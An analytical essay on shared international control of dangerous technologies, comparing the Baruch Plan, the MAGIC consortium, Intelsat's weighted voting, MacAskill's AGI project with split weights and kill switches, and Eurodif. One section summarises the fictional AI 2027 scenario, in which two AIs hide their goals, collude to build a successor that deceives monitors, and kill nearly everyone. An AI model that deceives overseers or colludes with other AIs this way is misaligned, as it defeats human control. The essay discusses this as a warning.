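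Baruch's most controversial change was to remove the veto over punishment. The UN Charter allowed the Security Council to punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed any penalty against itself. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants, with no veto to protect the offender. He thought there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the possible punishments included atomic attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the report Baruch had started from. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received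 the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Several Americans thought the clause was pointless as well. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if any state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. Acheson also thought the veto would have little effect, since a breakdown of atomic control would mean a breakdown of the UN. They seem right about punishing a great power, which would have meant war under any voting rule. But the Authority would also have made everyday decisions, such as where to build plants and which reactors to license, and a state that expected to lose every vote had good reason to care who made them.

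### The Soviet objections and the December vote

The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. The commission consisted of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada, and most of them sided with the United States. Soviet diplomats objected that, without a veto, a Western majority would run the Authority and could interfere throughout the Soviet economy.

They also objected to the order of events. Surveys and inspections would come early, but the United States would give up its bombs only after the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could collect the information and then abandon the plan with little to lose. Wallace made the same criticism at the time. He said that Moscow had only two cards to play, one of which was American ignorance of its atomic research, and the plan required it to show both at the start.

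On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed roughly the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two UN committees, one for exchanging scientific information and one for compliance, would answer to the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. The Soviet Union was building a bomb at the time, and the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could establish this. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet Union did not expect the United States to accept, and made the proposal for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

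In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since no scheme could work without Soviet consent, the other delegations understood the abstentions as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their weapons programmes during the talks. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, including hydrogen bombs, by 1959. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them.

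### The order of concessions

The sequencing problem arises whenever two sides must each give up something that protects them and cannot do it all at once. Suppose each side holds an asset worth 40, and both would be better off if both gave theirs up. If one side gives up its whole asset first, the other can keep its own and leave the deal. If they take turns giving up slices worth 4, a cheated side loses only one slice, and both have reason to continue while the rest of the deal is worth more than one slice. The final slice is still a problem, because whoever holds it will give it up only if the peace that follows is worth more than keeping it.

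In 1946 neither side could have given up its advantage gradually in this way. Much of the Soviet Union's protection lay in secrecy. A survey that located its mines and laboratories would have permanently ended that secrecy and given American bombers a list of targets. The United States could have scrapped its bombs one at a time, but while no other country had any, even a few would have preserved its monopoly. It would therefore have lost little power until it scrapped the last few.

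Barnard and colleagues thought the timetable might determine whether states accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked once accepted. That was probably too optimistic, since a state that regretted joining could leave midway. Zaidi and Dafoe add that monitoring thorough enough to reveal a secret weapons programme may expose more than the inspected state will tolerate. The later section on shared auditing covers methods that might reduce this exposure.

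### Whether any version could have succeeded

One view is that the world missed a real chance to avoid the nuclear arms race. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the report as such an opportunity and says that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's amended version of the plan. People who hold this view can point to how much depended on who happened to be involved. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Baruch had spoken about the veto so often that he had little room to compromise on it.

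Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. Some historians suspect that Baruch intended his plan as propaganda from the start. The evidence about Moscow is more limited, but it also suggests little commitment to an agreement. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met in December 1945. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

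The second view seems stronger. The consultants' version would have removed the quarrel over the veto, but it kept America ahead during the transition, and Stalin would still have had to let foreign officials run mines and plants on Soviet soil. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, attributes the failure to states' general reluctance to give up sovereignty, which would have been an obstacle to either draft. The episode suggests that better drafting would not be enough, although a single case with a very unusual Soviet leader does not prove that rivals can never agree on a common owner.

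### MAGIC, a monopoly on advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most direct AI counterpart to the 1946 authority, a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run, to be lowered as training becomes more efficient. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips, and refuse chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue as before.

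Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think checking a model after training is too late. Dangerous abilities might emerge during training, so somebody has to be able to stop the run. They also expect safer designs to be slower and less profitable, and so to lose in an open market. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as existing ones. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough.

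The consortium would share its results among all members, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on to one more country. For security reasons, Hausenloy and colleagues propose broad participation in the ban but would admit far fewer people to the most advanced research. Most members would therefore receive benefits without control. *MAGIC* includes no voting rule, although a related proposal, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight". Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan.

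A voting rule for such a body is hard to choose. The *Summary* of a draft treaty from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, proposes a ban on large training runs under an executive council of the United States and China, which would decide unanimously. The council would also approve challenge inspections, so the rule, read literally, would let either government block an inspection of its own data centres. This is the kind of protection Baruch was trying to remove. Majority voting would raise the old Soviet objection, and in a council of two any majority would have to be unanimous. A coalition with weighted votes and an American majority, which the next section examines, avoids deadlock by giving up the claim to treat rivals as equals.

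Hausenloy and colleagues also depart from the 1946 report in their choice of site. They would put the main facility in a neutral, stable country and name Singapore as an example, partly because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A small host is less likely to try to dominate the other members, but it could not stop a great power from seizing the facility. If all the weights and the best researchers were there, the other members would be left with nothing comparable. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be closer to the strategic balance. They warn that it would make security and control harder.

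### Consensus-1, a treaty built into a machine

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written as a forecast, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a very different kind of world monopoly. In one of its two endings, an American company and its Chinese rival keep racing until each has a superintelligent AI. Neither AI has the goals its developers intended, and both hide this. By 2029 the two countries have built huge arsenals of robots and drones. They then agree to stop expanding them, use AI peacefully, and replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, programmed to want both countries to flourish.

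If it worked as advertised, Consensus-1 would solve the commitment problem. Neither government would have to trust the other's future leaders, because the system would keep honouring the deal however their relative strength changed. But the two existing AIs propose the arrangement and design the successor. They bargain with each other instead of fighting, and build a system that serves their own aims. International monitors watch the Americans install Consensus-1 on their chips, and a similar ceremony takes place in China, but the monitors can't tell what goals the new system has, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

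Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation", and they hope that nothing like it happens. They warn about governments handing power to AI systems whose goals nobody has verified. This matters for shared control because two suspicious governments, each relying on its own AI, could both miss the same deception if both AIs gain from it. The story is not evidence of how likely this is. Its other ending is more hopeful on this point, since researchers expose a dishonest AI by questioning isolated copies and finding that their answers conflict.

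That second ending also resembles the events of 1946. In December 2027, diplomats consider several options, including merging the two countries' research into one international project. They do nothing, because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced that technical checks would guarantee the other's honesty.

### How the plans compare

| Plan | Who decides | What each side gives up, and when | What happens to a violator |
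|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International authority, with no veto over punishment | Soviet secrecy early, American bombs late | Penalties fixed in advance |
| Gromyko plan | Security Council, with the veto | American bombs within three months | Punishment under domestic law |
| MAGIC | Unspecified | Large training runs outside the consortium, from the start | Loss of access to chips |
| Consensus-1 (fiction) | The AI, nominally for both countries | Each country's own AI, replaced under monitoring | The AI has no rival left to restrain it |

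MAGIC appears to reverse the order the United States proposed in 1946, since the leading countries would stop first. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that it could begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development. Countries further behind would give up something they could not yet do. However, the leaders would keep their existing models, chips and trained staff, so they could resume with a lead if the plan collapsed. This advantage is much like the "favorable position" of 1946. A rival might reasonably ask for more before closing its own laboratories, such as joint control over part of the leader's computing power.

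The governments in *AI 2027* each give up an AI system of their own for a replacement. This looks fairer than the Baruch Plan, but once the old systems are gone, each government depends entirely on the replacement and cannot return to an earlier stage. Under a real agreement, governments could keep the old systems in storage for a trial period. This would protect each side against betrayal, but it would also preserve its ability to break out of the agreement.

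Enforcement in MAGIC depends mostly on control of chips, and so on the few countries that design and make them. Those countries could quickly cut off a small violator, but they would have much more trouble with one that already had large stocks of chips or the factories to make more. If the United States broke the rules, other members would gain little by threatening to withhold American-designed chips. The plan therefore binds its weaker members far better than its strongest, whose promises most need enforcing. By contrast, the fictional treaty's Consensus-1 could overpower any government, so no government could correct it.

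### For and against a single owner

The best argument for a world monopoly is that it could end the race. A developer with competitors falls behind whenever it stops to investigate a worrying result, and its government may press it to continue for fear of a rival state. A sole developer could stop for five years, or use safer designs that perform worse, which *MAGIC* treats as a kind of tax on safety. Sharing the benefits would also give excluded states less reason for sabotage. Any large training run outside the project would be an unambiguous violation, as an outside uranium plant would have been under the Baruch Plan.

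All of this depends on the ban holding. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could eventually let developers build powerful models with little computation, in which case monitoring chips would no longer reveal who was breaking the rules. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than targeted, partial enforcement. Governments are far from achieving either. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want talks between the two countries to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and access to American models.

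Even a successful monopoly would be dangerous, because whoever captured it would face no competitor. The host country or a faction on the governing board could try to take control, or staff could train a hidden loyalty (a concealed tendency to serve one party) into the system. Members that had closed their own laboratories would have few people able to detect this and no system of their own to use against it. An honest mistake would be dangerous for the same reason. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution.

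*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from some of the *AI 2027* team, proposes slowing the race without putting AI under a single owner. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, spreads power widely and keeps the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that such a slowdown would involve "multiple companies across multiple countries". This keeps outside checks, and a country that loses trust in the arrangement still has a working AI industry. It also leaves every participant able to start racing again, so it needs more inspection than a monopoly would.

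The 1946 idea of a strategic balance suggests a middle option. One organisation could own the model while keeping complete copies of the weights, and enough compute to run them, in several rival countries. A government that seized its local copy would then gain no immediate advantage over the others. But every additional site gives thieves another target. The balance also requires that other governments have time to respond, which Baruch put at about twelve months for a seized nuclear plant. A government that seized an AI site could use the system the same day. If it used the system to improve the next model before the others reacted, it might soon gain an advantage even though they had all started with the same model.

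## Intelsat and the plan for an AI project with weighted votes

In 1964 the United States, which was far ahead of its allies in communications satellites, founded Intelsat with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat owned a global satellite network and gave each member votes in proportion to its investment. The United States started with 61% of the votes and later accepted a cap of 40%. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an AGI project on the same pattern, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Intelsat is evidence that a dominant state can keep a promise to give up votes. But the United States kept that promise while its lead was shrinking, and the leader of an AGI project might be growing stronger.

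### Why the United States shared its satellites

The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, and the US government wanted a quick success in a field where it was ahead. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it also wanted to bring satellite links to developing countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which would have served mainly the profitable routes between rich countries. The US government committed to an international system before consulting any other government or working out how the system would operate.

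In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to act for the United States. Comsat was a private company, although the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They then negotiated as a bloc, and the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia to balance them.

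The United States could launch satellites alone, but it needed other countries to run a global network, which gave the weaker side something to bargain with. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so foreign governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. The United States also needed radio frequencies for space, and the international body that allotted them gave each country one vote.

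### The voting rules of 1964

The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) lists each member's quota, which set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat had 61.0%, slightly more than the 60.1% that Forethought gives. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Twelve other European partners shared the remaining 9.9%.

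Most questions needed only a majority of votes cast, so Comsat could decide them alone. On fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, Comsat needed at least 12.5 more votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so Comsat also needed some European support. But after sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for the main decisions about getting the first global system running. A united Europe could therefore delay those decisions for two months but could not block them if the three other partners sided with Comsat.

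The partners had only 39 votes in total, so they could not decide anything without Comsat. New members together could never hold more than 17%, and the existing members' quotas shrank in proportion to make room for them, so Comsat would always keep at least 50.6%.

Comsat held most of the votes and, as the system's manager, also wrote most of the proposals. It drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose the contractors, although the governing committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. The committee also had to approve each ground station before it could connect, and approval of a particular station was not among the fourteen protected matters. Read literally, the rules let Comsat refuse any partner's station on its own.

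There is little sign that it abused this position. Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. The members may have agreed, or the partners may have seen no point in voting against a majority they could not beat.

### How the American share fell

The partners accepted these terms because they were temporary. The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, and members were to aim for a replacement by the start of 1970. American negotiators had expected to accept less favourable terms later in exchange for early control, and they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. This was easier because the old terms stayed in force until members had settled new ones. The replacement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

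By the time of the negotiations, Intelsat had about 69 members. An American participant recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the members wanted a truly international organisation, not one dominated by the United States. Much of the argument concerned Comsat's double role as manager and largest voter. The United States offered little at first. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US position paper, proposed keeping Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and adding an annual assembly of minor importance.

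Europeans also wanted to be free to build regional satellites. A declassified memo in the National Archives discusses a proposal that would have let them do so after consulting Intelsat, without needing its approval. Comsat's representative favoured the proposal, but the memo urged the government to instruct the company to vote against it. So although Comsat was a private company, partners who negotiated with it were also negotiating with the US government.

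The talks opened in February 1969, and about a year later Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis of a treaty. The treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), limited any one governor to 40% of the votes on the board. A major proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. On a board of 25, any 22 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to block a proposal the others supported. Comsat also lost the management of the system, after a transition that ended in 1979.

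Nobody could have forced the United States to accept this, because the treaty needed approval from members holding two thirds of the old quotas and Comsat still had more than half. But the United States had reasons to keep its promise. It already had what it most wanted, a system that reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. It needed the partners' ground stations and their business. European industry was catching up, so a quarrel might have led the partners to build their own network sooner. In terms of the earlier worked example, A's chance of winning was falling, which made A's promise to share much easier to believe.

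### Intersputnik and the sale of Intelsat

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and organised a rival, Intersputnik, which followed in 1971. A secret report that the CIA partly declassified in 2011 dates the first firm evidence of the plan to April 1967. Intersputnik's founding agreement, as amended in 1996, gives each member one vote and puts the headquarters in Moscow. In the first years, members used free channels on Soviet satellites. Bulgaria and Poland each had the same vote as the Soviet Union, but because the organisation depended on Soviet equipment, they probably had less influence than Britain had at Intelsat with its 8.4% share.

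Intersputnik stayed small. By the mid-1980s Intelsat had 108 members and served nearly 170 countries, according to *Cooperation and Competition*. The Soviet Union itself was a paying customer of Intelsat and sent observers to its meetings. *Soviet Space Cooperation* reports that the country showed interest in joining in 1985.

Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001. Fibre-optic cables and other satellites had taken much of its business, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to court developing countries. A small treaty body called ITSO remains to hold the company to its public duties, but countries that once had votes now rely on a contract with whoever owns the network. ITSO's amended treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, includes a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation" to customers who depend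 heavily on the satellites. When another satellite company, SES, moved to combine with Intelsat, ITSO had to work out how the deal affected its role. Its *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) discusses this question.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's note closely follows the early Intelsat model. He describes it as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the organisation does not currently plan to take the research further. The note's numbers are still worth checking because few proposals of this kind contain any.

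The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The members would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. They would also agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project.

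The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments and to companies. Companies would receive profits but no votes.

A simple majority would settle most questions, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include the limits on the model's specification, the choice of company, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. Forethought says the aim is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave daily business to the United States. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who favours tradable shares in an AI company, has criticised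 the Intelsat model.

### Who would win the votes

With 52% of the vote, the United States would decide every ordinary matter alone. Major decisions would need two thirds, and the nine founders together would hold 67%, so if they agreed, the other countries and buyers could not stop them with their 33%. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares of about 1.9% each and one of them dissented, the remaining founders would have 65.1% and would need outside support.

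This assumes that every share carries a vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and shares without votes were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. It could also pass the test alone on the first day, before anyone had bought shares. MacAskill also leaves it unclear whether countries in good standing that have not joined could vote with their part of the 10%.

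| Which shares carry votes | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with governments buying the 23% | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All but the 23%, which companies buy | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Small purchases can change the result. If governments bought slightly more than one percentage point of the 23, the United States would fall below two thirds, although it would then need the support of only one small founder. A simple remedy would be to count shares without votes in the total, so that two thirds always meant 66.7 of 100.

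When the United States can pass the first test alone, only the second test prevents it from making major decisions by itself. Six of the nine founders must agree, so the United States needs five of the other eight. But the draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's note omits this test and requires only two thirds of the votes. It also lists treaty amendments among the major decisions. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could approve the limits on the model's specification by itself and then rewrite the treaty. The omission is probably a slip, since the note's main text is clear about the second test, but in a dispute the members would have only the treaty's wording to rely on.

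### A share of votes and a share of power

Suppose three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the state with 2 votes has as much voting power as the others. If they have 52, 24 and 24, the first state decides the result however the other two vote. Intelsat's partners were in the same position as those two states on ordinary matters, despite having 39% of the votes.

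Two standard indices measure a state's voting power. The Banzhaf index is based on every combination of supporters that could pass a proposal. A state is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without it, and its power is its share of all these decisive positions. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on every order in which the states could join the supporters one at a time. A state's power is the share of these orders in which its joining makes the proposal pass.

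If companies hold the 23%, the United States can pass a proposal alone under the draft treaty, so both indices give it all the power. If the founders' test applies as well, a proposal passes when the United States and at least five of the other eight founders support it. The United States is decisive in all 93 such combinations. Each other founder is decisive only in the 35 where it is one of exactly five founders supporting the United States. The Banzhaf index for the United States is therefore 93 / (93 + 8 × 35), or about 25%. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 4/9, or about 44%, because it makes the proposal pass in the four ninths of orders in which it arrives sixth or later out of nine.

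| Test for major decisions | US, Banzhaf | US, Shapley–Shubik | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | 25% | 44% | 9% (Banzhaf) or 7% (Shapley–Shubik) |

The two indices give quite different figures for the second row, so neither measures influence precisely. Both treat every alignment as equally likely, although Britain or Australia would probably side with the United States more than half the time. They also do not reflect the fact that the United States could block any major decision alone, while the other founders would need four votes to do so. Still, on either index, leaving one sentence out of the treaty reduces the other founders' share of power from more than half to zero.

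Even a well-drafted voting rule binds the United States only while the others can hold it to the result. MacAskill's treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. At Intelsat, everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the second negotiation, but under MacAskill's treaty the United States might be far stronger by then than when it signed. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose dominance was growing might be less willing to trade away its later influence. The draft does not specify what happens if the second negotiation fails. If the interim terms continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States would gain by stalling.

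Intelsat's members also had less to fear from one another than members of an AGI project would, because their armed forces set up separate satellite systems. An AGI that can design medicines could probably plan cyberattacks too. MacAskill therefore proposes physical safeguards as well as weighted votes.

### Splitting the weights

The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using secret sharing, a method invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. In practice, the project would probably encrypt the weights with a single long number, the key, and split only the key, because the weights are enormous.

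In a simple example of the method, any two of three states can recover the key, which is 17. A dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 17, such as y = 17 + 3x, and gives each state one point on it. The first state gets 20 (the height at x = 1), the second 23 and the third 26. Any two points fix the line, so any two states can trace it back to 17. A single point is not enough, because lines through it can lead to any key. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gives no hint at all. When six of nine states are needed, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to fix, so five states that pool their shares still learn nothing about the key.

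Up to three founders could lose their shares or refuse to cooperate without locking the others out. Under the voting rules, the United States can veto the release of the weights, but any six of the other eight founders could unlock them without its share if they had a copy of the encrypted file. A second layer of encryption, with a key that only the United States held, would restore its veto.

The more serious limit is that a model can run only while chips are working with its weights in usable form. Half of those chips would be in the United States, so once six founders had unlocked the model for use, the host would physically possess machines containing it. Some processors decrypt data only inside the chip, which makes copying harder. But the partners would then have to trust the chip's designer, probably an American company, and a government that controls the building can attack the hardware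 for as long as it likes. Computing on data that stay encrypted throughout is possible, but far too slow for a frontier model.

The same problem arises earlier, during training. The company that trains the model has all the weights before anyone splits them, and the candidates MacAskill mentions (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are American or have an American owner. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can direct such a company. Splitting the weights is therefore useful mainly for a model in storage, such as one the founders have not yet agreed to release.

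### A kill switch for each founder

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres. MacAskill includes the switches in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. In the worked example, once B could wreck A's system with little loss to itself, there was again a range of bargains that both sides preferred to war. The switches would give the partners the same power without missiles or hackers, and with the United States' agreement.

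To deter a seizure, the switch must still work after the seizure has begun, but soldiers inside a data centre can cut the cable that carries the stop signal. A safer design would let the chips run only while they keep receiving fresh permission from the founders. Even then, the United States could copy the weights to one of its many data centres outside the project, where no founder's switch would reach them. The switches therefore deter a seizure only if copying is difficult or the founders notice it very quickly.

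Switches that let any founder stop the system also invite blackmail. A founder with 2% of the equity could threaten to stop a system that ran everyone's hospitals unless it got a larger share. Such a threat is most credible from a government that could manage without the system, so founders would have an incentive to keep their own backups. An outside power might find it easier to bribe, hack or frighten the weakest founder than to attack the data centres. Even if each founder had only a 1% chance each year of using its switch by accident or under pressure, the chance that at least one did so would be 8.6% in a year and about 60% over ten years, assuming the risks were independent.

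Requiring any two founders to act together would reduce the yearly figure to about 0.3%. The requirement would weaken deterrence only slightly, since an American seizure would presumably alarm more than one government. A founder that the others had turned against would lose its protection, but requiring two founders still seems better than having nine separate switches.

MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept kill switches. He mentions a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A founder with 2% of the chips could then do little damage, which mostly removes the danger of blackmail. This version also removes much of the deterrent, because the United States could carry on with its own chips.

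### Whether the United States would join

MacAskill appeals mainly to American self-interest. The project would give the United States substantial control over a monopoly on AGI, and others would help pay for it. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the 10% set aside for countries in good standing brings in no money, the United States would pay about 58% of that cost. It would also get priority access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and foreign researchers might be more willing to work on the project.

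Allies could also make threats. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's lithography machines, which no other company can currently supply. Other governments could threaten to close their markets to American AI or to start a joint programme of their own, as Europeans did with Airbus.

The United States also has good reasons to refuse. Nine governments would decide more slowly than one, and more people could leak the project's secrets. American companies would need permission for their largest training runs. The United States would give up some control over the most important decisions about a technology it already leads. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off British users without having other American departments review the order, so the United States seems unlikely to give New Zealand a kill switch.

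The project's prospects depend largely on what American leaders believe about AI. If they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, sharing the cost may appeal to them, but their allies are unlikely to make drastic threats. If they expect an intelligence explosion, MacAskill thinks they will give up much more for an agreement, and frightened allies will threaten more. He considers the project more likely in the second case, but thinks the first case is more likely to occur. The second case may be less favourable to the project than he suggests, because leaders who expect an intelligence explosion will also expect to gain far more from controlling AGI alone. Allies have the most leverage before the United States has bought the chips it needs, which may be before its leaders expect an intelligence explosion.

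MacAskill also argues that the allies' threats need not be very credible, since the plan requires so little of the United States. That is true if the United States can win every vote, but much less true if the plan includes the founders' test, split weights and kill switches, which are the parts that would make the promise to the allies hold. In another footnote he says he is now less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe.

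### How China might respond

China could join the project but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would not agree to that. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders, despite its central place in chipmaking, to make Chinese membership more likely. Intelsat offers a partial precedent. According to notes to the treaty in the United Nations series, Taiwan's government withdrew in December 1976 and China joined the following August. However, joining Intelsat did not require China to stop developing satellites, while this project would require it to stop training frontier models without permission.

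China would get little influence in return. It has about 17% of the world's population, so its automatic share would be about 0.9% of the equity if every country were in good standing. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board. Even if China bought all 23% for sale, it would still hold less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. If the founders agreed, they could also vote that a country outside the project was no longer in good standing, which would shut it out of all trade in AI.

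The Soviet Union refused a permanent minority position in 1946, and it later built Intersputnik while buying service from Intelsat. Similarly, China seems likely to buy whatever access the project sells while continuing its own programme, perhaps in secret. MacAskill lists the risk of racing or conflict with China as a drawback of his plan compared with a project under the United Nations.

His plan offers countries in good standing a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. If that promise were broken, China's nuclear weapons would give it some protection that most countries lack. But the promise would come from a project under American control, and it would matter most once that project had become much stronger than China. Chinese leaders might trust something they could hold or check themselves more, such as a stock of advanced chips on Chinese soil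 or a right to inspect the founders' data centres. Washington would probably find either harder to accept than the promise.

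## Eurodif and Urenco, two uranium companies owned by several states

In the 1970s Iran acquired about a tenth of Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium at a single plant in France. Iran remained a shareholder for decades but never received any of the uranium. Over the same period Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were equal partners in another enrichment company, Urenco, and that partnership has lasted more than fifty years. Both companies produced enriched uranium that their owners wanted for power stations, using technology that governments guarded as a military secret. The two cases offer some evidence on whether a shareholding in a strategic technology gives a foreign government any influence over it.

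Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 4%. Enrichment raises that proportion. The same methods can raise it far enough for a bomb, so the countries that have mastered them rarely share them.

### How Iran came to own a tenth of Eurodif

Eurodif began as a European project. A French Senate report by Genton (1980), *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif*, says that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the early talks but left because they preferred the gas centrifuge, which separates the two kinds of uranium by spinning them as a gas. France had already mastered gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through porous barriers. France went ahead in 1973 with Belgium, Spain and Italy, and Iran joined later.

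The partners argued hard over where to build the plant. The Belgian and Italian sites were at least as good as the French one on economic and technical grounds, and Italy offered larger tax breaks. France prevailed because its Atomic Energy Commission owned the process. According to Genton, France's gains included three quarters of the orders for a plant costing 15 billion francs and better protection for the secret of the barriers. France also avoided the political risk of relying on a plant abroad for a crucial stage of its fuel supply, a risk the other owners had to accept.

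In February 1975 Iran agreed to lend the French commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment, according to the French Court of Cassation's judgment in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Iran also took 40% of a new company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly held 10% of Eurodif. Each owner could take enriched uranium in proportion to its capital. At full capacity the plant could supply about a hundred large reactors, so Iran's share would have fuelled about ten. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

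Iran's 10% of Eurodif's capital probably did not give it 10% of the votes. French bodies held the other 60% of Sofidif, so they could decide how Sofidif voted unless a side agreement prevented it. A 1977 US report, reproduced in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, gives France 28% of Eurodif directly, Italy 25%, Belgium and Spain 11% each, and Sofidif 25%. Including its share of Sofidif, France had paid for 43% of Eurodif. If it also cast all of Sofidif's votes, it controlled 53% of the votes, a majority it would not have had without Iran's investment.

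### The revolution and the frozen loan

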